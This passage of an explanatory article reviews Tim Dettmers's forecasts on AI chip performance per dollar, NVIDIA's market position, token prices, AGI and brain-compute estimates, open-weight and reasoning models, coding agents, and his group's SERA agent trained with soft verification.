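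The research group Epoch AI corrects for this by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. By that measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. The improvement was about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Dettmers made his November 2024 forecast after a long period of slow improvement, just before the jump.

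The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of performance per dollar with 16-bit speeds and power ratings from NVIDIA's specifications. The GB200 and GB300 are versions of Blackwell.

| Chip | Introduced | Performance per dollar (H100 in late 2025 = 1) | Trillion 16-bit operations per second, per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 1.76 | 2.08 |
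| GB300 | 2025 | 2.33 | 1.79 |

At the same number of bits, performance per dollar rose 2.7 times from the A100 to the GB200, and performance per watt rose by about the same factor. GPUs therefore did not peak in 2018, but their improvement slowed. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which puts the P100 at about 0.06 on the table's scale. This means performance per dollar grew about tenfold in the four years from the P100 to the A100, when Tensor Cores arrived, and less than threefold in the next four.

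The GB300 fits Dettmers's account best. It does 4-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast as the GB200, but 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic no faster, and it uses more power. Epoch AI's measure counts the 4-bit speed. Without that advantage, the GB300's score drops from 2.33 to about 1.55, below the GB200's. Even the GB200's gain over the H100 comes largely from its size. It is two and a half times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, but it has two pieces of silicon instead of one, so each piece is only about 25% faster.

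Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is evidence against his view. When NVIDIA presented it in January 2026, the company promised 4-bit training arithmetic 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell's and a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second instead of 8. Part of the arithmetic gain again comes from short numbers, but the bandwidth gain does not. Dettmers had named better memory as one of the few remaining ways to improve hardware but expected little from it, and a 2.75-fold increase in one generation is large for the part of the system he considers the main obstacle. Epoch AI's price series ends before Rubin, so how much Rubin improves performance per dollar is still unclear.

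Prices are also an imperfect guide to physical limits because they include profit. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 on Epoch AI's scale and Amazon's Trainium2 scores 4.38, far above any NVIDIA chip. The comparison favors the Google and Amazon chips because Epoch AI values them at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, but values NVIDIA's chips at what customers pay. Even so, part of the apparent slowdown in NVIDIA's performance per dollar may come from its profit margins, which competition could reduce without any new physics.

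### NVIDIA's advantage

Hsu asked Dettmers in 2023 whether investors, who then valued NVIDIA at about a trillion dollars, had accounted for the effects of quantization. Dettmers said NVIDIA's advantage was mostly in training, then in its software and user community. He said someone running a model only for themselves needs high memory bandwidth and little else. For that purpose, AMD's GPUs were good value and Apple's chips were getting better support. He left open what would happen with companies that serve many users at once, where other bottlenecks matter.

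Investors who sold NVIDIA shares because of this would have regretted it. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the company's value at $4.5 trillion in early 2026 and found that AMD and Intel had narrowed the performance gap without threatening its dominance. In Epoch AI's data, about 80% of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 went to NVIDIA's H100-class and Blackwell chips. But most of that money came from companies with large data centers, and Dettmers had been talking about laptops and home computers.

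His remark about software has held up, and it applies to large-scale inference too. SemiAnalysis found that when DeepSeek V4 Pro came out, the two main open-source programs for serving models ran it immediately on NVIDIA's chips. On AMD's MI355X, the original low-bit version was unusable on the first day, and spreading the model over several machines still did not work when SemiAnalysis wrote its report.

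Competition has nevertheless grown, and NVIDIA has had to respond in inference. In the podcast interview *Dylan Patel* (2026), the analyst says rivals would beat NVIDIA on cost and performance if it sold only its main chip. He sees NVIDIA's deal for Groq, a designer of inference chips, as a way to cover more of the market. SemiAnalysis (2026) wrote in October that Amazon's Trainium, which it had associated with inference, was now good for training as well. If that continues, NVIDIA could lose ground even in training, where Dettmers thought it safest.

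### The price of tokens

On Dev Interrupted, Dettmers predicted that the price of tokens would fall a little further and then rise, "not right now, but very soon". If chips stop improving, he reasoned, the supply of tokens can grow only as fast as companies can build and power more chips. Demand could grow much faster. His own use of tokens was doubling about every ten days, or growing about eightfold a month. Companies would keep buying tokens as long as they earned more from them than they spent, and would bid up the price.

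In mid-2026 good models were still very cheap. The programmer Simon Willison reported that DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.27 per million written, and thought it might offer the best value of any model. At those rates, it would cost $1.67 for an agent to read ten million tokens and write one million. The model has 304 billion parameters in a 167-gigabyte file, or about 4.4 bits per parameter, so low precision helps keep it cheap. One model's price cannot show a trend, and Dettmers had expected prices to fall before they rose.

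The shortages he described are real. Epoch AI reported in *Data Insights* (2026) that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not processor silicon, held back AI chip production in 2025. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency named scarce power equipment and grid connection delays as obstacles to data center growth, though it still expected data centers to double their electricity use by 2030.

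Supply is growing quickly despite these obstacles. SemiAnalysis counted 60 gigawatts of data-center capacity under construction in late 2026 and expected 50 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027. It was less sure of 2028, mainly because of a freeze on permits in Texas. A shortage of factory capacity or permits could raise token prices for a few years, but it wouldn't show that computation has reached a physical limit, because factories can expand and governments can issue permits.

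## What does he expect AI to achieve, and how have his forecasts fared?

Seven weeks after publishing his essay against AGI, Dettmers wrote in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) that university laboratories might match the best companies' coding agents on private code by the end of the year. This forecast is consistent with the essay, because he expects AI to become a very powerful tool but never to do everything that people can.

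He gave the shortest version of his argument on Manifold in 2023, when Hsu asked whether AGI might arrive within three to five years:

1. Across species, intelligence rises with the brain's processing power, and a single human brain is more powerful than all of today's supercomputers.
2. Computer hardware will not improve much more.
3. Computers will therefore not reach the processing power of a human brain.

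Dettmers acknowledged that a machine might need less processing power than a brain to be equally intelligent. He said that brains cannot use backpropagation, the usual way of training neural networks, and that it is more efficient than what they do, so "we might be able to get there". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, made him doubt this, because it had been very expensive to build yet got lost when he asked it a narrow expert question. He compared this to the "last mile" in self-driving, where a car handles ordinary traffic long before it handles rare situations. He expected AI to beat humans at many tasks and fall short at others, and he would not call that AGI.

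He had been more categorical three years earlier. In *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* (2020), a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, he wrote that AGI would be physically impossible with classical computers. He thought hardware might become a hundred times more capable, and that better network designs might add another factor of ten to a hundred. He believed that only quantum computers could go further, and that if they had not produced AGI by about 2037, nothing would.

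Much of his disagreement with the other forecasters was about what counts as AGI. Posting as tim_dettmers, he required that an AGI make no "silly" mistakes that a competent person would avoid. He said that if an AGI could make such mistakes and only had to solve problems better than humans on average, his forecast would be close to Ethan Perez's. Perez gave a 25% chance that developers would reach AGI by scaling up and combining existing methods, probably around 2029, and spread most of the remaining probability over the century. The follow-up post *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* also attributes Dettmers's unusual forecast to his definition.

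In the 2025 essay, Dettmers made physical work an explicit part of the definition of AGI. He expects robots to have little effect because the data they learn from is too expensive to collect in the physical world. He also says that factories are already automated and that most of the unsolved tasks, such as stitching sleeves onto T-shirts, are not worth much. But he calls physical work the largest sector of the economy, and machines have barely entered construction, cleaning or nursing. If the remaining physical tasks were worth little, an AI that could do everything else would have most of the economic effect people expect from AGI, even if it didn't meet his definition.

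### Comparing computers with brains

Estimates of how much a brain computes vary widely. In a 2015 blog post, Dettmers estimated about 10²¹ operations per second, and called that an underestimate because proteins and genes inside neurons also process information. *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near* (Byrnes, 2021) explains how he calculated the figure. For each neuron, Dettmers paired every synapse, a contact where signals arrive, with every branch of the fibers that carry signals to the cell body. He counted 25 operations per pair, to combine five recent moments at the synapse with five at the branch.

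Byrnes objected that most synapses are not on the branch they are paired with. A simulation could process the synapses, then the branches, and add the two workloads instead of multiplying them. It could also keep a running summary of the past and skip the many synapses that have not fired recently. Together these changes make the estimate about 50,000 times smaller. Byrnes asked readers not to treat the result as his own estimate and deferred to Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ operations per second were more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ at less than 10%.

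Whether Dettmers's first premise holds depends on which estimate of the brain's computation is used. A GB200, the Blackwell chip in the earlier table, performs about 2 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt. At that rate, Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second take 480 watts, less than one chip uses. Dettmers's 10²¹ take 480 megawatts, or about 400,000 chips, which is less than 1% of the data-center capacity that SemiAnalysis counted under construction in late 2026. A brain needs only 20 watts, so it is far more efficient on either estimate, but a very large data center could reach even Dettmers's figure. His better objection is that chips lose time communicating. In 2020 he wrote that doubling the number of GPUs sometimes doubled the training time, so 400,000 chips working together may fall short of a brain's computation.

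A machine may not need to match the brain to have human abilities. Simulating the brain would be one way to get those abilities, so the compute it would take is an upper limit on what they require, but Dettmers's argument needs a lower limit. One commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* pointed out that networks with a few hundred thousand artificial neurons already seemed to control robots about as well as insects control their bodies. Conventional control software, such as that of Boston Dynamics, seemed to do better than small animals while using about one operation per synapse.

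AI's results in mathematics are stronger evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (2026) reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The same month, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solution to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, as quoted by Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*.

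These are narrow expert questions, the kind GPT-4 failed on. They are also evidence against the 2025 essay's claim that even a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would fill gaps in what people can do without extending the frontier. They are weaker evidence about the last mile, because a computer can check every step of a proof and reject the mistakes.

Self-driving cars have borne out his comparison in part. The last mile has taken years, but the cars became useful before they had finished it. Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, and the company found that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026). That month, California barred them from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure.

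### Adapters, open models and reasoning

On Manifold, Dettmers predicted that people would soon run one quantized base model with many adapters, each fine-tuned for a narrow job, and that software would send each request to the right adapter. He based this on scaling laws for fine-tuning, which are formulas that predict performance from model size and the amount of data. He took these to mean that a large model trained for a narrow task could become reliable enough to work without supervision.

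Apple built almost exactly this for its phones. *Introducing Apple's On-Device and Server Foundation Models* (Apple, 2024) describes a quantized model of about 3 billion parameters with adapters for jobs such as summarizing. But for more demanding work, people mostly use general models. By 2026 Dettmers himself was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for programming, grant proposals, blog posts and conference reviews. He adapted it to each job with instructions and examples, without training the model.

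His November 2024 forecast about open-weight models failed within about a year. He told Interconnects that "we are at the end of open source models now" and that no open model would reach the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. He was partly right about Meta, which released two Llama 4 models in 2025 but not the largest. Chinese companies, however, released stronger open-weight models. In December 2025, four months after GPT-5 came out, Dettmers wrote that for coding he preferred Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones and well past GPT-5.

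In the same interview he predicted that open source would win anyway. He thought useful products would combine several models and processing steps, and that outsiders could assemble such systems more freely than a single company's customers could. He was right that models would become parts of larger systems, but closed companies built the leading systems, including the agent he uses. Dettmers conceded in his essay that open-weight models had not had the expected impact. He blamed the cost of serving large models to only a few users, which he expects better software to reduce.

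He was most clearly wrong about reasoning. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Dettmers called this "a really bad research direction". He said neuroscientists often explain reasoning as working memory, the ability to hold information briefly and manipulate it, and he believed working memory had little to do with intelligence. He thought o1 reasoned perfectly but was not useful. The host, Nathan Lambert, didn't use o1 either, though he considered it the most interesting technical development of the year.

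All the leading developers have since trained their models to reason. Dettmers's account of his later work also counts against his forecast. He writes that open models could finally use tools with few errors after the release of Qwen 3, an open-weight family with better reasoning. Kimi K2 Thinking, the model he preferred for coding, is also a reasoning model.

### From "useless for code" to agents

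Dettmers also told Interconnects that he found AI models "pretty useless for code", though he was describing his own work more than making a forecast. He conceded that they could write routine code and helped him in programming languages he didn't know well. On problems that required expertise, they produced code that looked sensible but made no sense in detail, and untangling it took him more time than he saved. The best models of the time fixed about 30% of the bugs in SWE-bench.

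Fourteen months later, in a post titled "Use Agents or Be Left Behind?", he wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of all code and text. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 this length was about an hour. By November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Dettmers had suggested in his December 2025 essay that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau, but none followed. However, someone still needs to check the work of a model that succeeds half the time.

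His view of how to use agents changed just as quickly. In 2024 he defined an agent as a system that makes its own plan and carries it out, and said, "I don't think that works." He preferred a pipeline in which a person sets the steps. In January 2026 he recommended letting agents work independently in short bursts, with human feedback in between. By April, on Dev Interrupted, he was advising listeners to let an agent work alone for as long as possible and to spend as little time as they could on instructions.

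He uses AI mostly for writing. He dictates his thoughts, and a model turns them into a draft in his style, which he edits. He says a model wrote more than 95% of the text of both the January post and "Why AGI Will Not Happen". A long blog post now takes him about three hours instead of days, and a four-page grant proposal takes an hour and a half.

Dettmers tried to automate his email and failed. He spent more than 100 hours building a system to sort his messages and draft replies, then timed himself and found that plain Gmail was faster, because he still had to read and correct whatever the agent wrote. He decides what to automate with a calculation from his years in factory automation. If a program takes ten hours to build and saves one minute a day, it takes 600 days to save the time spent building it. He thinks people should sometimes ignore the result, because a failed attempt teaches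 skills that make the next one easier.

On Dev Interrupted he even said that tokens now roughly measure productivity, though not in every job. He said his own consumption was doubling about every ten days. At that rate it would grow almost a hundred-billionfold in a year, so he was describing a short burst. Tokens are also an input to the work, and an agent that keeps trying without making progress uses more of them than one that solves the problem at once.

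### SERA and soft verification

Dettmers and his colleagues at Ai2 built a coding agent, SERA (Soft-Verified Efficient Repository Agents), with five researchers and at first only 32 GPUs. They wanted a company to be able to train a small open-weight model on its private code, much as QLoRA had made it cheap to adapt a chatbot.

His first experiments, in 2024, had used a model with 8 billion parameters that solved almost none of the SWE-bench problems. When he studied records of its attempts, he found that it was bad at copying. It would misspell the name of a function, get an error and abandon a sound approach. Software that looked up the nearest real name raised its score to 7%, and repairing incomplete commands raised it to 14%. Further fixes of this kind brought it to 24%, close to the 25% of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

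Once open models could copy reliably, the remaining problem was a shortage of training data. An agent learns from trajectories, step-by-step records of another model solving a problem. The usual way to produce them is to plant a bug in working code, have a strong model repair it, and run software tests to confirm the repair. Testing takes computing time, and it works only for the parts of a program that have tests.

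SERA's developers replaced the tests with soft verification. They pick a random function in working code and tell a larger "teacher" model that there is a bug somewhere downstream of it, although they have not planted one. The teacher explores the code and usually finds something to improve, such as an unhandled special case or an inaccurate comment. A model then writes a bug report based on the teacher's change. The teacher starts again from the original code with only the report, and the software compares the two changes line by line. In an earlier version of the method, the developers kept the trajectory if the changes overlapped by at least half.

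Some of the resulting data is wrong, but models trained on it do well. On Dev Interrupted, Dettmers explained that a weaker model mainly needs to learn how to get from an instruction to the right files and then to a change. The exact change matters less at that stage, though he thinks reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, may be necessary later. The method also provides almost unlimited data. The developers use a list of 51 common types of bug, so a program with 1,000 functions can yield 51,000 trajectories.

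Generating 7,000 trajectories for one repository took the equivalent of one GPU running for 19 days. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on them matched its teacher, the open-weight GLM-4.5-Air, and with enough data outperformed it, because the teacher had not been trained on the private code. According to Dettmers, SERA's basic version beats the previous best open-source method and costs $500 to reproduce. On the podcast, he said training a specialized model costs about $700.

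These are the developers' own results. Dettmers writes that a model of SERA's size will not match the best closed models for now, and that SERA tends to submit its work too early as a result of its training. He told Dev Interrupted that he wants to apply the method to models of about 350 billion parameters, which he thinks could surpass the leading models on a company's own code.

### Slow gains in productivity

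Dettmers compared AI with the arrival of office computers in all three of these interviews. Companies bought computers because they sped up individual jobs, but he told Interconnects that the whole economy took about 20 years to become more productive. On Dev Interrupted he gave the usual explanation, that a computer has limited use until a company combines it with other digital tools. He thinks AI already makes people more productive, but most of the growth will come when they combine several AI tools. His essay applies the same idea to countries. He believes China, which subsidizes the everyday use of AI, has a better strategy than the United States, where companies compete to build the most capable model.

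He doesn't expect this to put software engineers out of work. He argues that computing power is limited, so agents can't do everything at once and somebody has to decide which tasks are worth doing. But he warns that people who can't use agents will struggle to find a good job.

In 2024 he thought he saw the first signs of faster productivity growth in recent figures, but said it was unclear whether AI was the cause. There was still no surge two years later, when the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, reported growth in output per hour at the low end of its range over the previous two years. The comparison with computers would explain why models that can do days of skilled work have had so little effect on the economy. It gives no reason to think that the models are near a limit, since computers kept improving throughout the 20 years it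 took companies to learn to use them.
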